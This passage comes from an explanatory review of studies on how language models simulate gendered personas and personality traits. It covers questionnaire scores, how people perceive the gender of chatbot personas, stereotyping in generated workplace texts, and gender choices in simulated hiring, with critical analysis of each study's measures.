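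Some demographic details still affect a model's answers when the prompt contains many other facts. Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė (2026), in *Plausible but Not Valid*, had 37 models answer 68 questions about attitudes to change, engagement and performance at work. The models answered as real Lithuanian employees, each described on a profile card with several facts. The researchers then changed one fact on a card and repeated the questionnaire. This compares each simulated employee with an otherwise identical copy, so differences between employees can't obscure the effect of the changed fact.

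| Fact changed on the card | Average change in the models' answers | Difference among the real employees |
|---|---|---|
| Job role | 0.49 | 0.46 |
| Education | 0.33 | 0.44 |
| Gender | 0.06 | No supported difference |

The changes are measured in standard deviations of the human scores. Changing the job role had a large effect even though it was only one fact among several, so the presence of other facts can't by itself explain why gender had almost none. The models seem to have treated gender as irrelevant to these questions. It may be irrelevant for people too, but the human sample can't show whether it is. Only about a quarter of the 263 employees were men, and the typical comparison between groups could reliably detect only differences of at least 0.45 standard deviations.

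These questionnaires don't measure the Big Five, and gender may matter more for "Worries a lot" than for questions about a reorganisation at work. The competing information in Jiang and colleagues' prompts was also more directly relevant than a job title. If a persona has just answered 5 to "Worries a lot", knowing its gender does little to help a reader guess its next sentence.

### Names and pronouns

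In an earlier experiment, described in *Identifying and Manipulating the Personality Traits of Language Models*, Caron and Srivastava (2022) gave models only a name. They tested BERT and GPT-2, two small models from before the era of chatbots. They turned a 50-item Big Five questionnaire into sentences with a gap, such as "David ___ has excellent ideas", and recorded which of five words, from "never" to "always", the model gave the highest probability. They repeated this with the 20 most common male names and the 20 most common female names in the United States over the past century. The table shows where the average scores would fall among about a million people who had taken the test.

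| Trait | BERT, male names | BERT, female names | GPT-2, male names | GPT-2, female names |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extraversion | 31% | 35% | 50% | 42% |
| Agreeableness | 29% | 34% | 16% | 19% |
| Conscientiousness | 49% | 68% | 59% | 64% |
| Emotional stability | 47% | 56% | 35% | 43% |
| Openness | 39% | 39% | 33% | 28% |

Both models gave female names slightly higher agreeableness than male names, as in people. But they also gave female names higher emotional stability, whereas the largest gap among people is that women score higher on neuroticism, its opposite. If the human scores follow a bell curve, the difference in stability is a little over 0.2 human standard deviations in each model. The largest difference, in BERT's conscientiousness, is about 0.5, far more than among people.

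Caron and Srivastava say that 20 names per gender are too few for firm conclusions. A name also suggests an age and a background, and the most popular names of the past century belong to people of different generations. The models had trouble with the questionnaire, especially double negatives such as "never don't like". The experiment is mainly of historical interest, as an early sign that a gendered word can change a model's answers without reproducing the human pattern.

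*Robust Bias Detection in MLMs and its Application to Human Trait Ratings* (2025) tested seven BERT-type models with male, female and non-binary pronouns. The gaps between men and women varied in size across models and often changed direction. On openness, the gap went one way in four models and the other way in three. By far the largest openness gaps were in two versions of a model called ALBERT, where results for the non-binary pronoun differed greatly from those for the other two. This may be weak evidence of how the models represent non-binary people, because the researchers used a newly coined pronoun, and such words are rare in the models' training text.

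### Newer models

Few studies have given current chat models male and female personas, tested their personalities and compared the gender gap with human data. The closest is *How Well Do Simulated Population Samples with GPT-4 Align with Real Ones?*, which used GPT-4o. The researchers rebuilt the samples of published studies from summary figures such as average age and the proportion of women, then had the model answer a short version of Eysenck's personality questionnaire as each simulated person, in six languages. The simulated women consistently scored higher on neuroticism, as real women do, but the researchers describe the match with human gender differences as only partial. The questionnaire has no agreeableness scale, so the study couldn't test the other trait with a large gender gap. There is even less evidence on non-binary personas in chat models.

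A demographic label can change a chat model's Big Five scores. In *Large language models can replicate cross-cultural differences in personality*, Niszczota, Janczak and Misiak (2025) told GPT-4 to play an adult from the United States or South Korea and gave it a ten-item test in the matching language. Their prompts didn't specify gender, and they suggest gender differences as a next step. GPT-4 reproduced the direction of the human difference on all five traits. On agreeableness, the gap between simulated Americans and Koreans was smaller than the human gap in points on the scale (0.74 against 0.96) but larger in d (0.88 against 0.48), because the simulated people varied less than half as much as real ones. Comparing d alone can therefore mislead by making the model seem to exaggerate a difference.

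*Anchoring LLM Gender Bias to Human Baselines* by Choi, Ahn and colleagues (2026), the most detailed recent study of gender, has the same problem. It asked models to judge someone else rather than play a woman or a man. Each model acted as a hiring manager who had just hired "Candidate A", was told only the candidate's sex, and filled in a 100-item HEXACO questionnaire about them. HEXACO's emotionality scale covers fearfulness, anxiety, dependence and sentimentality, and it shows larger gender gaps than neuroticism does. The study covered six models and four languages, with 400 runs for each sex in every combination of model and language.

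The table gives d for emotionality, where a positive number means that the model rated women higher. The numbers in brackets are the gap in points on a 1-to-5 scale, calculated from the paper's standard deviations.

| Rater | English | Korean | Japanese | Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 1.49 (0.41) | 2.04 (0.41) | 1.72 (0.53) | 1.52 (0.36) |
| GPT-5.2 | 1.76 (0.43) | 0.93 (0.23) | 1.47 (0.42) | 1.35 (0.35) |
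| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.80 (0.17) | 0.64 (0.12) | 0.69 (0.24) | 0.81 (0.23) |
| DeepSeek | 0.18 (0.03) | 0.26 (0.06) | 0.52 (0.21) | 0.11 (0.03) |
| Syn-Pro | 0.19 (0.06) | 0.22 (0.07) | 0.54 (0.21) | 0.32 (0.10) |
| HyperCLOVA X | 0.06 (0.02) | 0.16 (0.05) | 0.09 (0.03) | 0.18 (0.06) |
| People, self-report | 0.98 (US) | 0.41 (South Korea) | 0.47 (Japan) | 0.65 (Hong Kong) |

Choi and colleagues emphasise that Claude's gap in Korean, measured in standard deviations, is five times the gap among South Koreans. The difference is much smaller in points. Claude's Korean ratings had a standard deviation of only 0.20, because all 400 "women" were the same unknown candidate and differed only by chance. If real Koreans' scores have a standard deviation of about 0.7, their gap is 0.29 points, and Claude's is about 1.4 times as large. In English, Claude's gap of 0.41 points would exceed the American one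 only if Americans' scores had a standard deviation below 0.42, which is lower than usual for personality scales. So Claude and GPT-5.2 probably understate the average difference between American women and men, although they appear to exaggerate it when the gap is measured in standard deviations.

The high d still matters when someone uses such a model to rate people. In Korean, the model would rate a randomly chosen female candidate higher than a randomly chosen male candidate more than 90% of the time. Among real South Koreans, a randomly chosen woman scores higher than a randomly chosen man about 61% of the time. Claude's average may be only moderately off, but Claude is stereotyping in the usual sense because it applies that average to almost every woman and man.

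If the models were following facts about each country, their gender gaps should be smaller in Korean than in English. GPT-5.2's gap fell by almost half, from 0.43 points to 0.23, and Gemini's also fell, but Claude's didn't change. When the 16 emotionality items were ranked by the size of their gaps, the rankings in two languages correlated at only .44 on average, so a model may have a realistic overall gap but unrealistic gaps on individual items. Syn-Pro, a model made for the Japanese market, nearly matched the Japanese d, but it exaggerated the gender gap in sentimentality and showed none in anxiety.

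The small gaps in the three Asian models are harder to interpret. To prevent habitual answers, the researchers scrambled the rating scale in every run, so that 2 might mean "strongly agree". A model that failed to follow the scrambled scale would produce gaps near zero whatever it associated with women. Choi and colleagues also argue that knowing a candidate had been hired should have weakened the models' stereotypes, as it does in people, but did not. However, every prompt included the hiring decision, so the experiment can't show what the ratings would have been without it.

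Models can miss the largest personality difference between men and women when they have more than a gender label to go on. In *Large language models can infer psychological dispositions of social media users*, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 estimated people's Big Five traits from their posts. The same people had also filled out a personality questionnaire, on which women scored clearly higher on neuroticism and slightly higher on agreeableness. Both models rated women higher on every trait except neuroticism, where their ratings of men and women did not differ significantly. The test statistic for the agreeableness gap was almost six times as large in the models' estimates as in the questionnaire scores. Women's posts may sound friendlier than men's, and people may not post about their worries.

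## Do people notice the gender a chatbot is told to perform?

People chatting with a persona might notice its gender even if its test scores don't show it. Fadaei, Moran and Yasseri (2026), in *A Cracked Mirror*, had 1,060 American adults chat with models instructed to write in a more masculine or more feminine way, then asked how masculine or feminine each model seemed. People did notice a difference, but it seemed much weaker to them than the instructions called for.

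These prompts asked for a style, such as "very feminine-coded language", rather than telling the model that it was a woman or a man. A model told "You are a woman" can write much as it would have anyway, as GPT-3.5 apparently did in the 2023 stories, where female and male personas hardly differed, but a model asked for feminine-coded language has to produce whatever it associates with that phrase. So the experiment tests whether models and people associate the same ways of writing with gender, not how a female persona would write without such a request.

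### Five chats of three minutes

Each participant had five three-minute text chats with a single model, either GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 or Mistral Medium 3.5. For each chat, the software randomly chose one of seven levels of masculinity or femininity and one of four topic conditions: sports, relationships, commuting or no set topic. Fadaei and colleagues chose sports and relationships because American men spend more time on sport and American women spend more time socialising. Commuting was meant to be neutral.

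The prompt required the model to write like a real person in an informal chat, in messages of up to 200 characters and without emojis. The model wasn't allowed to give a name or state its gender, nor were participants allowed to ask. Participants knew from the start that they were talking to an AI, and 90% still thought so at the end. After each chat, which had five or six exchanges on average, they rated their partner from "very masculine" (0) to "very feminine" (6) and explained why.

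The researchers had registered their plan before collecting the data. The table shows the results for all 5,264 usable chats.

| Style requested in the prompt | Average rating | Median | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, very masculine | 1.76 | 2 | 1.44 |
| 1, moderately masculine | 1.98 | 2 | 1.36 |
| 2, slightly masculine | 2.27 | 2 | 1.40 |
| 3, neither masculine nor feminine | 2.73 | 3 | 1.30 |
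| 4, slightly feminine | 3.52 | 3 | 1.34 |
| 5, moderately feminine | 3.88 | 4 | 1.45 |
| 6, very feminine | 4.27 | 5 | 1.49 |

The average rose at every step. The two extreme prompts were 2.51 points apart, a large effect (d ≈ 1.7). Neighbouring levels were much harder to tell apart, and "very masculine" and "moderately masculine" differed by only 0.22 points. The largest step, 0.79 points, was from the neutral prompt to "slightly feminine". The step from neutral to "slightly masculine" was 0.46 points, so a slightly feminine style seems to stand out more than a slightly masculine one.

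With the neutral prompt, participants rated the models as slightly masculine on average. The average of 2.73 is 0.27 points below the midpoint of 3, a gap of more than five standard errors, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. The lean appeared mainly at the levels between the two extreme prompts. The averages for the extremes were almost equally far from 3, so participants weren't simply shifting all their ratings towards "masculine".

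The topic mattered mostly when the prompt asked for a masculine style. With all three models, partners given this prompt seemed most masculine when discussing sports and least masculine when discussing relationships. The topic made little consistent difference when the prompt asked for a feminine style.

GPT-5.5 generally seemed less masculine than the other models under masculine prompts, and Mistral seemed the most feminine under feminine ones. Mistral's chats averaged about seven exchanges, compared with about five for the other two models, so its partners had more text to judge.

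The participant's own gender made little difference when the prompt was "very masculine" or "very feminine". At the levels in between, the models seemed a little more masculine to women than to men. This result is tentative because the p-value for the neutral prompt was .047, which would not be significant after correcting for tests at all seven levels. However, *Gender Biases in Error Mitigation by Voice Assistants* (2023) found a difference in the same direction. On a scale where 5 was the most masculine, women rated the assistants' voices 3.45 on average and men rated them 3.17.

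### What people based their ratings on

When the prompt asked for a feminine style, the models wrote longer messages, with interjections such as "aww" and endearments such as "sweetie" and "darling". Some participants found this warm or cheerful, and others found it annoying or felt treated like children. When the prompt asked for a masculine style, the messages were shorter and more direct. Participants called them logical and to the point, but also blunt or rude. One described a Mistral persona as a "gym bro", and another thought a Claude persona sounded like a teenage girl. GPT-5.5 seemed to exaggerate less, although a single "honey" led one participant to rate it slightly feminine.

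The topics a chatbot discussed could affect its perceived gender more than its writing style did. One participant rated a chatbot told to be "very feminine" as slightly masculine because its knowledge of mixed martial arts reminded them of their husband or brother.

Some participants questioned their own reasoning. One treated football as a masculine cue, then added that she was a woman and had watched a game the day before. Another chose the midpoint because both men and women can enjoy basketball. A non-binary participant objected to the question and answered on the condition that it was only about men and women.

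Fadaei and colleagues offer these comments as illustrations and didn't count how often each cue came up. But similar cues appear in *Beyond or within the binary?*, for which Lai and Tang (2026) interviewed 12 young people in China about the chatbots they used every day. One felt as if a logical, lecturing reply came from an older male student. Another, who had used a chatbot for counselling, compared it to a mother or older sister. These were ordinary chatbots, so people can read blunt and warm styles as gendered even when nobody has asked the model for them. With only 12 participants, some of them recruited through personal networks, the study can't show how common this is.

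### Gender as performance

Fadaei and colleagues base their interpretation on the philosopher Judith Butler's theory of gender performativity. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Feminist Perspectives on Sex and Gender*, Butler holds that gender is "a doing rather than a being". In Butler's view, someone becomes a woman by repeatedly dressing, moving and speaking in feminine ways, whereas people usually assume that she does these things because she is already a woman.

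Butler's theory lets researchers describe a language model's gendered behaviour without supposing that the model has a gender. It is close to Shanahan and colleagues' view that there is no authentic voice behind a chatbot's characters. In Butler's account, though, people repeat gendered acts until these seem natural, and society punishes those who do their gender "wrong". The models had only a short instruction and three minutes, and faced no such pressure.

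Hafner, Valdivia and Rocher (2025) used the same theory in *Gender Trouble in Language Models* to test how 16 models represent gender. They measured the probability each model assigned to different endings for sentences such as "The person who has testosterone is". Most models tied "a man" and "a woman" closely to physical sex, and larger models did so more strongly. Some assigned words such as "nonbinary" and "genderqueer" a lower probability than random nouns that don't describe people. If newer models still represent gender this narrowly, they may have few learned associations to use when prompted for language that is neither masculine nor feminine.

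The theory also explains why Fadaei and colleagues don't call any rating correct. If gender depends on what people do and how others interpret it, the number in the prompt isn't the chatbot's true gender, and a participant who gives a different number hasn't made a mistake. The participant may understand "very feminine" differently, or may not see "darling" as a sign of femininity.

The rating scale still treats masculinity and femininity as opposites, which the theory doesn't require. A partner who writes "sweetie" while discussing martial arts may get a 3, and so may one who gives no gender cues. Separate scales for masculinity and femininity would distinguish these partners.

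### Male unless something suggests otherwise

Earlier research also found that people tend to think of a chatbot as male if nothing indicates its gender. Wong and Kim (2023), in *ChatGPT Is More Likely to Be Perceived as Male Than Female*, showed people short videos of ChatGPT doing tasks such as summarising text. When participants had to choose a gender, 75% chose male. When another group could also answer "neutral", 93% chose it, 7% chose male and nobody chose female. Most people therefore don't seem to firmly believe that ChatGPT is male, but they tend to choose male when they have to pick a gender.

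People also tended to see ChatGPT as male when they weren't asked directly about gender. Wong and Kim asked 400 people to give ChatGPT a human first name. Of the names that participants classed as male or female, 81% were male. The most popular name was Chad, which sounds like "chat", but the male share was still 78% without the names that began with "Ch".

The result reversed after participants watched a video in which ChatGPT gave a user emotional support, and only 31% leaned towards seeing it as male. Wong and Kim attribute this to the stereotype that men are competent and women are warm.

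People assign gender to robots and fictional characters as well as chatbots. *Gender and Robots* (2022), a literature review, reports that people usually think of robots as male, even robots that don't look human. When parents read to their children, they call most characters of no stated gender masculine, but call the helpful and caring ones feminine, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. People may therefore be applying to chatbots a habit they already have with unfamiliar characters.

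The models' language could contribute too. Guilbeault and Desikan (2026) found in *The Male Abstraction Bias in Internet Culture and Large Language Models* that 12 language models associated abstract words more with men and concrete words more with women. But the average correlation was only about .17 in size, which explains about 3% of the variation between words. The finding is also about vocabulary rather than conversation.

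Names, branding and grammar can override the male default. *Alexa, Google, Siri* (2021) found that people online mostly called voice assistants "she" if the name and branding suggested a woman, but usually called Google Assistant "it". In Japanese, the words for "I" can indicate the speaker's gender. *Silver-Tongued and Sundry* (2024) found that when ChatGPT used one that is supposed to be neutral, people found it somewhat feminine. Urdu verbs can also show the speaker's gender. A menstrual health chatbot described in *Designing Around Stigma* (2026) used feminine forms for itself, although its designers hadn't asked for them. The subject may have influenced this.

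The 2.73 in Fadaei and colleagues' experiment may not reflect the gender that people perceive in a chatbot by default, because the neutral prompt was still about gender. It described the whole scale from masculine to feminine and told the model to stay in the middle. A model might follow that instruction by dropping friendly phrases it would normally use, and the plainer style could then seem masculine. In that case, the instruction itself would have caused the masculine lean. Fadaei and colleagues also warn against treating this condition as an unprompted baseline. Measuring such a baseline would require chats in which the prompt doesn't mention gender.

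### Why the ratings stay near the middle

Participants' average ratings ran from 1.76 to 4.27, rather than the 0 to 6 that would have matched the prompts exactly. The limits of the scale explain part of this narrowing. Nobody can give a rating below 0, for example, so any disagreement about a "very masculine" partner raises the average. But the ratings were also compressed near the middle of the scale, where going from "slightly masculine" to "slightly feminine" changed the prompt by two points and the average rating by only 1.25.

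Another possible explanation is that many participants chose the midpoint because they couldn't tell or didn't want to stereotype. Suppose that a share $g$ of them always answered 3 and the rest matched the prompt exactly. The average for the "very feminine" prompt would then be

$$3g + 6(1-g)$$

which equals 4.27 if $g$ is about 58%. The same calculation for "very masculine" gives 59%. The two figures agree well, but the explanation can't be right in this simple form. If more than half of the participants had answered 3, the median would have been 3 for both prompts, and it was actually 5 and 2.

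The medians suggest that many participants got a strong impression of femininity from "very feminine" partners, while many others got almost none. At least half of the ratings for these partners were 5 or 6, so for the average to be only 4.27, the other half must have averaged about 3.5 or less. For "very masculine" partners, the median and the average were both close to 2, so the typical impression was mild.

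The models probably contribute as well. Participants got their model at random, so a general reluctance to use the ends of the scale can't explain why GPT-5.5 seemed less masculine than the others under masculine prompts. The limit on message length and the ban on emojis also removed some ways of showing gender.

In this experiment, only the person who took part in a chat rated it. Researchers would need several people to rate each conversation to separate the effect of the text from that of the raters. If they all gave a "very masculine" partner a 2, the model probably wrote in only a mildly masculine way. If their ratings ranged from 0 to 4, they must have interpreted the same words differently. The experiment also had no human chat partners for comparison. Three minutes of texting with a real man or woman might not produce ratings near the ends of the scale either.

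## Does an assigned personality change how a model stereotypes men and women?

Participants in Fadaei and colleagues' study often took bluntness as masculine and warmth as feminine, and both are also signs of personality. A prompt that sets only a personality may therefore change how masculine or feminine a model's writing seems, and perhaps also what the model assumes about men and women. *Personality Shapes Gender Bias in Persona-Conditioned LLM Narratives Across English and Hindi* (Kumar, Gautam and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 23,400 short texts by six models. Several traits affected the writing more than the persona's gender did. The researchers describe this as a change in stereotyping, but their score measures something slightly different.

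### Workplace writing in English and Hindi

Most prompts told the model to play a man or a woman with one of 50 jobs in India and write a paragraph that person might produce at work, such as a nurse's patient report or a taxi driver's record of the day's rides. Half of the jobs are stereotypically male in India and half stereotypically female. The prompt also described a high or low level of one of nine traits: the six HEXACO traits and the "dark" traits of Machiavellianism (calculated manipulation), narcissism and psychopathy (callous, impulsive behaviour). For comparison, each model also wrote texts without an assigned personality, as a man, a woman and a person of unstated gender.

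To score the texts, the researchers listed about 200 stereotypical words for each sex and put them into short sentences such as "This is ___". An embedding model then turned each sentence into a list of numbers, which is similar for sentences with similar meanings. The average of the male sentences, $c_m$, and the average of the female ones, $c_f$, served as reference points. The score of a new sentence $s$ is

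$$b(s) = \cos(s, c_m) - \cos(s, c_f)$$

where the cosine is 1 if two lists point in the same direction and 0 if they are unrelated. A sentence with a similarity of .42 to the male average and .38 to the female one scores +.04. The score of a whole text is that of its most extreme sentence, so a text with sentences at +.03, −.04 and +.02 scores −.04, although its average is slightly positive. Using the average instead gave the same direction for 87% of the texts.

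The table shows the percentage of texts that leaned male.

| Model | English, no personality | English, personality | Hindi, no personality | Hindi, personality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 nano | 57 | 65 | 77 | 78 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 56 | 69 | 60 | 71 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 61 | 63 | 59 | 64 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 55 | 56 | 62 | 64 |
| Gemma 3 1B | 33 | 54 | 54 | 56 |
| Falcon-Mamba 7B | 39 | 51 | 46 | 59 |

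Without a personality, five of the six models leaned further towards male in Hindi than in English. Adding a personality raised the male share in all twelve comparisons, but each figure without a personality is based on only about 150 texts, with a margin of error of about 8 points. Only five of the increases are clearly larger than chance: those for Llama and Falcon-Mamba in both languages, and for Gemma in English. The personality texts also include no narrators of unstated gender, unlike the texts without a personality.

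The dark traits moved the scores towards male, though narcissism did so more weakly than Machiavellianism and psychopathy. Agreeableness, honesty-humility and conscientiousness also moved the scores towards male, about as much as the dark traits did, which doesn't fit the paper's summary that dark traits amplify stereotypes and kind ones weaken them. Openness and emotionality moved the scores towards female, and extraversion had no significant effect. Machiavellianism, psychopathy, agreeableness and honesty-humility all had larger effects than the gender label. The effects went in the same direction for male and female personas but were larger for the male ones, and they were larger in English than in Hindi.

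### What the score picks up

A high score means male-coded language, whoever the narrator is. A female welder who writes in a commanding tone gets a high score even though she contradicts the stereotype of women. If Machiavellianism raises the scores of both sexes, it makes the male personas more stereotypical and the female personas less so.

The word lists are another problem. The English male list includes "bribe", "bully", "cheat" and "deceive", so a scheming narrator of either sex will probably score as male. It also includes "comfort", "compassionate" and "courteous", which may be why agreeableness had the same effect. The female list includes "frightened", "timid", "weep" and "worry", so an emotional narrator will tend to score as female. Some entries, such as "diabetic" and "byzantine", have little to do with gender, and "help", "protect" and "fight" are on both lists.

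In Hindi, verbs can show the speaker's gender, and the lists use masculine forms for men and feminine forms for women. A female narrator may therefore score as more female just by using correct grammar. Kumar and colleagues also tried another embedding model, LaBSE, but preferred theirs partly because it separated the personality conditions more clearly. Their model is designed for Indian languages, which is a good reason to use it, but choosing the model that shows a clearer effect can also make the effect look stronger than it is.

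The researchers checked their results with three annotators, who read 100 pairs of texts and chose the more stereotyped text in each pair. Both texts had the same job and gender, but only one had an assigned personality. The majority picked the one with a personality in 66% of English pairs and 72% of Hindi pairs, more than guessing would likely produce. This supports the claim that personality prompts add stereotypes, but the paper doesn't report whether the annotators' choices matched the automatic scores. The annotators may also have learned from their instructions to pick whichever text had more personality, because the "stereotyped" text in all three worked examples had a withdrawn or self-doubting narrator, such as a bus conductor who avoids small talk.

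Some of the sample texts are more convincing evidence of stereotyping than the scores. Gemma wrote as a male and a female engineer, both assigned high emotionality. The man calls his blueprint a masterpiece and names it "The Iron Phoenix", while the woman shivers at everything that could go wrong. Since their job and assigned trait are the same, the difference suggests a stereotype. But the researchers selected this pair as an illustration. Counting such differences across all the matched pairs would test this directly.

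### Questions with a right answer

Kumar and colleagues took their HEXACO descriptions from *Exploring the Impact of Personality Traits on LLM Bias and Toxicity* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025), which used them with a simpler measure of stereotyping, the social bias test BBQ. Each BBQ question follows a description of a situation involving people from two groups. The description doesn't contain the answer, so the correct response is always "unknown". The bias score is the percentage of answers that match a stereotype minus the percentage that contradict it.

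Personas that were less honest and less humble had higher bias scores on the gender questions. The score rose from 1.2 to 2.9 in GPT-4o mini, from 2.3 to 4.7 in Llama 3.1 70B, and from almost 0 to 1.0 in Qwen2.5 72B. Low agreeableness also raised the score in all three models, but by less. These effects are small. Llama's 4.7 means that in 100 questions, it gave about five more answers that matched a stereotype than answers that contradicted one. But these scores are easier to interpret than the story scores, because a persona can't raise them just by using words like "cheat".

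### Inventing people to fit a personality

*The Personality Trap* reverses the task by giving the model a personality and asking it to supply the gender. The researchers gave five models 826 completed Eysenck questionnaires and asked for a biography of each respondent, including gender, politics and religion. They then changed the answers to maximise neuroticism and repeated the task. In a third version, they did the same with psychoticism, a trait psychologists associate with aggression and antisocial behaviour.

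The table shows the percentages of women and non-binary people among the invented respondents. Nearly all the others were men.

| Model | Women, original answers | Women, maximum neuroticism | Women, maximum psychoticism | Non-binary, original answers | Non-binary, maximum neuroticism | Non-binary, maximum psychoticism |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 91 | 91 | 89 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-4o | 26 | 30 | 5 | 29 | 40 | 89 |
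| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 88 | 98 | 1 | 3 | 1 | 97 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 22 | 30 | 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Maximum neuroticism raised the share of women in three of the five models. Since women score somewhat higher on neuroticism than men in real populations, some increase is realistic. The size of the realistic increase can be estimated. If both sexes' scores follow bell curves with the same spread and the averages differ by $d$, then moving $z$ standard deviations up the scale changes the ratio of women to men from $w/m$ to

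$$\frac{w'}{m'} = \frac{w}{m}\, e^{dz}$$

The original questionnaires averaged 3.08 out of 6 on neuroticism, with a standard deviation of 2.42, so the maximum score is about 1.2 standard deviations above the average. With the human gap of 0.40, the ratio of women to men should rise by a factor of $e^{0.48}$, or about 1.6. It rose by a similar factor in GPT-4o (1.7) and Llama 3.1 70B (1.5), but by a factor of more than 30 in Claude. The increase in Claude's share of women, from 88% to 98%, understates this change because there were few men to begin with, and their share fell from 8.9% to 0.3%.

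This estimate is rough, partly because the gap of 0.40 comes from Big Five questionnaires rather than Eysenck's. But it suggests that GPT-4o and Llama may have applied roughly the real difference between women and men, while Claude treated neuroticism as almost exclusively female.

The models' baseline shares of women were much less realistic. From the same 826 questionnaires, GPT-3.5 generated people who were 91% women, while Llama 3.2 3B generated no women. GPT-4o had answered the questionnaires as simulated members of a student sample that was 79% female. Switching models changed the share of women far more than raising neuroticism did.

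Maximum neuroticism also made the invented people more politically progressive. The progressive share rose from 35% to 48% in GPT-4o, from 9% to 21% in Claude and from 37% to 50% in Llama 3.1 70B. Maximum psychoticism had more extreme effects. In GPT-4o, 98% of the people became progressive. In Llama 3.1 70B, the share of Christians fell from 61% to zero, 80% of the people became atheists, and the share of men rose from 78% to 94%. The researchers cite human studies that link both traits to liberal politics, and psychoticism to being male and less religious.

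The researchers know of no research that links psychoticism to being non-binary or LGBTQ+, and they warn that the models may be treating these identities as a kind of disorder. The questionnaire suggests a somewhat different explanation, because a maximum score on its six psychoticism items describes someone unconventional more than someone violent. The items include whether the respondent would take dangerous drugs, prefers to go their own way rather than follow rules, and thinks marriage is old-fashioned. GPT-4o turned one such profile into a non-binary freelance artist in Portland, Oregon, who finds marriage outdated. This is still a stereotype, because although non-binary people may well be less conventional on average, that wouldn't make nearly all unconventional people non-binary.

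### When does a real difference justify a guess?

A model that invents a population should reproduce real differences between men and women, so it would be slightly wrong to make highly neurotic people half female and half male. The model is stereotyping when it exaggerates a real difference, as Claude did, or makes one up.

BBQ asks about particular people, so a model that names the woman because women do something more often is guessing, even if it is right about women in general.

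Stories are harder to judge. An anxious female engineer is a believable character, so bias can only be shown across a large set of stories, if anxiety is far more common among their female engineers than among real ones. Kumar and colleagues had no writing by real Indian professionals for comparison, so their study can show that the models' language changed but not whether it became less realistic.

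Population differences matter least when the prompt says that two people are equal in every relevant way. Chaturvedi and Chaturvedi (2025) set up this situation in *Who Gets the Callback?* using 332,044 real job advertisements from an Indian government website. For each advertisement, the model had to invite either "Mr. X" or "Ms. X" to an interview, and the prompt stated that both had the same skills and background. Even if most nurses are women, that is no reason to prefer Ms. X for a nursing job.

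### Choosing between Mr. X and Ms. X

In the basic test of six models, the order of the names strongly affected some models' choices. Ministral 8B chose the woman for 1% of the jobs when the prompt named the man first and for almost 100% when it named the woman first. The model was mostly picking the first name, so testing only one order would have misleadingly shown an extreme gender bias. Llama 3.1 8B chose the woman 41% of the time in either order, so Chaturvedi and Chaturvedi used it to test ten personality descriptions, a high and a low version of each Big Five trait.

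They also measured how much the model sorted men and women into different occupations, with an index of segregation:

$$D = \frac{1}{2}\sum_{o}\left|\frac{f_o}{F} - \frac{m_o}{M}\right|$$

Here $f_o$ and $m_o$ are the numbers of jobs in occupation $o$ for which the model chose the woman and the man, and $F$ and $M$ are the totals over all occupations. For example, if there are 100 nursing jobs and 100 welding jobs, and the model picks the woman for 60 of the nursing jobs and 40 of the welding jobs, the index is 20%. To compare personas fairly, the researchers used the model's probabilities for each answer and adjusted the cut-off until the model chose women for half of the jobs.

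| Assigned personality | Woman chosen, when the model answered | Refused to choose | Segregation when women win half |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41% | 6% | 25% |
| High openness | 95% | low | 32% |
| Low openness | 26% | low | 30% |
| High conscientiousness | 23% | 1% | 35% |
| Low conscientiousness | 48% | 27% | 5% |
| High extraversion | 44% | 1% | 28% |
| Low extraversion | 61% | low | 25–26% |
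| High agreeableness | 79% | low | 25–26% |
| Low agreeableness | 11% | 64% | 14% |
| High emotional stability | 43% | low | 25–26% |
| Low emotional stability | 45% | 25% | 6% |

Openness had the largest effect on how often the model chose the woman, but this may be due more to politics than to personality. The description of high openness includes the phrase "your views are liberal", and the description of low openness includes conservative views. When the model played 99 famous historical figures instead, the figures it considered more open also chose women more often. These included campaigners for women's rights such as Mary Wollstonecraft, who chose the woman for 99% of the jobs, so politics could be part of that result too.

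The openness results also show that a model can favour women and still stereotype them. The highly open persona nearly always chose the woman, but when the researchers adjusted the cut-off so that women won half of the jobs, it sorted men and women into different occupations more than the default model did.

Chaturvedi and Chaturvedi conclude that less agreeable personas stereotype less, because segregation fell from 25% to 14%. Their other results make this doubtful. When women won half of the jobs, their jobs paid roughly 9% less than men's in the default model and roughly 36% less under low agreeableness. The pay gap grew under eight of the ten personality descriptions and shrank only under low conscientiousness and low emotional stability, where the model may have been choosing carelessly. A model that chose at random would produce almost no segregation and no pay gap, but it would be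 useless for selecting job applicants.

### What a refusal means

The personas refused for different reasons. The careless one stayed in character with answers such as "Can't be bothered", as did the anxious one, which said that the thought of a job interview was stressful. The disagreeable persona often said that it "cannot provide a response that promotes or glorifies harmful or discriminatory behavior", which Chaturvedi and Chaturvedi suggest may be a principled stand against bias.

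The character's description probably triggered the model's safety training, and the default assistant answered instead of the persona. A principled refusal would be strange for a character whose description mentions "immorality" and "selfishness" and says that it would take advantage of others to get ahead. The results for historical figures support this explanation. The model refused 99% of the time when told to choose as Adolf Hitler, and less than 1% of the time as Elvis Presley. Chaturvedi and Chaturvedi attribute the refusals for controversial figures to the model's safeguards.

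Refusals also help explain why low agreeableness seems to reduce stereotyping in this study but increased it in Wang and colleagues' experiment. In BBQ, a model can answer "unknown" instead of guessing and be marked correct. The hiring prompt offers only two names, so a refusal is the nearest equivalent, but the researchers excluded refusals when they calculated how often the model chose women. Across all the advertisements, the disagreeable persona chose the man for about 32%, the woman for about 4% and neither for 64%. It therefore treated the candidates equally more often than any of the other nine Big Five personas, but it strongly favoured men when it chose.

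## What does this mean for chatbots sold with a personality?

Selling a chatbot with a personality may be less safe than companies' descriptions imply. Prompts that change one trait often change others, and experiments from 2026 suggest that a change of tone can also affect whether the answers are right. Companies usually describe personality as a matter of tone. OpenAI, for example, defines it for customers as "the style and tone ChatGPT uses when responding to you" and says that changing it affects neither ChatGPT's abilities nor its safety rules.

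### What customers can choose

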